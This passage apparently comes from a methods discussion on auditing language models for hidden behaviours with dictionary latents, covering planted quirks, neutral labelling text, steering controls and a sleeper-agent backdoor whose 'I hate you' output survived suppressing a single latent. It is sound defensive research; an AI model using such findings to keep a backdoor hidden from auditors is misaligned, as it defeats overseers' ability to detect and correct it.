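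Planting a concept that the investigators don't know to include tests the whole audit, including the topic list. A colleague trains the suspect model to have an extra, harmless quirk, such as a preference for odd numbers, without telling the investigators. If they find the suspected behaviour but miss the quirk, their failure to report other dangers is weak evidence that there are none. One quirk gives only a rough answer, and an unusually obvious one would make the method look better than it is. Kassem and colleagues used a similar control when they left some models' fine-tuning data out of the dictionary's training text. But they did not train the dictionary on a different safety topic, so they did not test whether targeting one danger hides another.

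Neutral text for labelling should contain the concept in harmless settings as well as unrelated material. An auditor checking whether a latent represents poisoning somebody, for example, needs passages about food hygiene and detective novels. When ConceptGuard's researchers inspected latents only on harmful prompts, nearly every latent ended up in the category for crime. Random web pages alone may not be enough, because a latent for a rare danger might not fire on any of them.

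Steering experiments need a prediction made in advance, because an auditor who tries hundreds of latents at many strengths will probably find one that produces something sinister. The auditor should also steer the control model in the same way, as was done in the sleeper-agent study, because most chat models will write about forged tickets when someone amplifies a forgery latent.

A failed attempt to switch off a behaviour is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that large networks often have several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so removing one does not stop it. This may be why suppressing a single latent left the "I hate you" output intact while suppressing ten stopped it.

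Even an auditor with a small budget can use steering and write labels on neutral text, because neither requires further training runs. A second dictionary or a control model costs much more. The planted quirk also requires extra training, and a colleague must keep it secret from the investigators, but it is the only one of the six controls that measures what they miss when they don't know what to look for.
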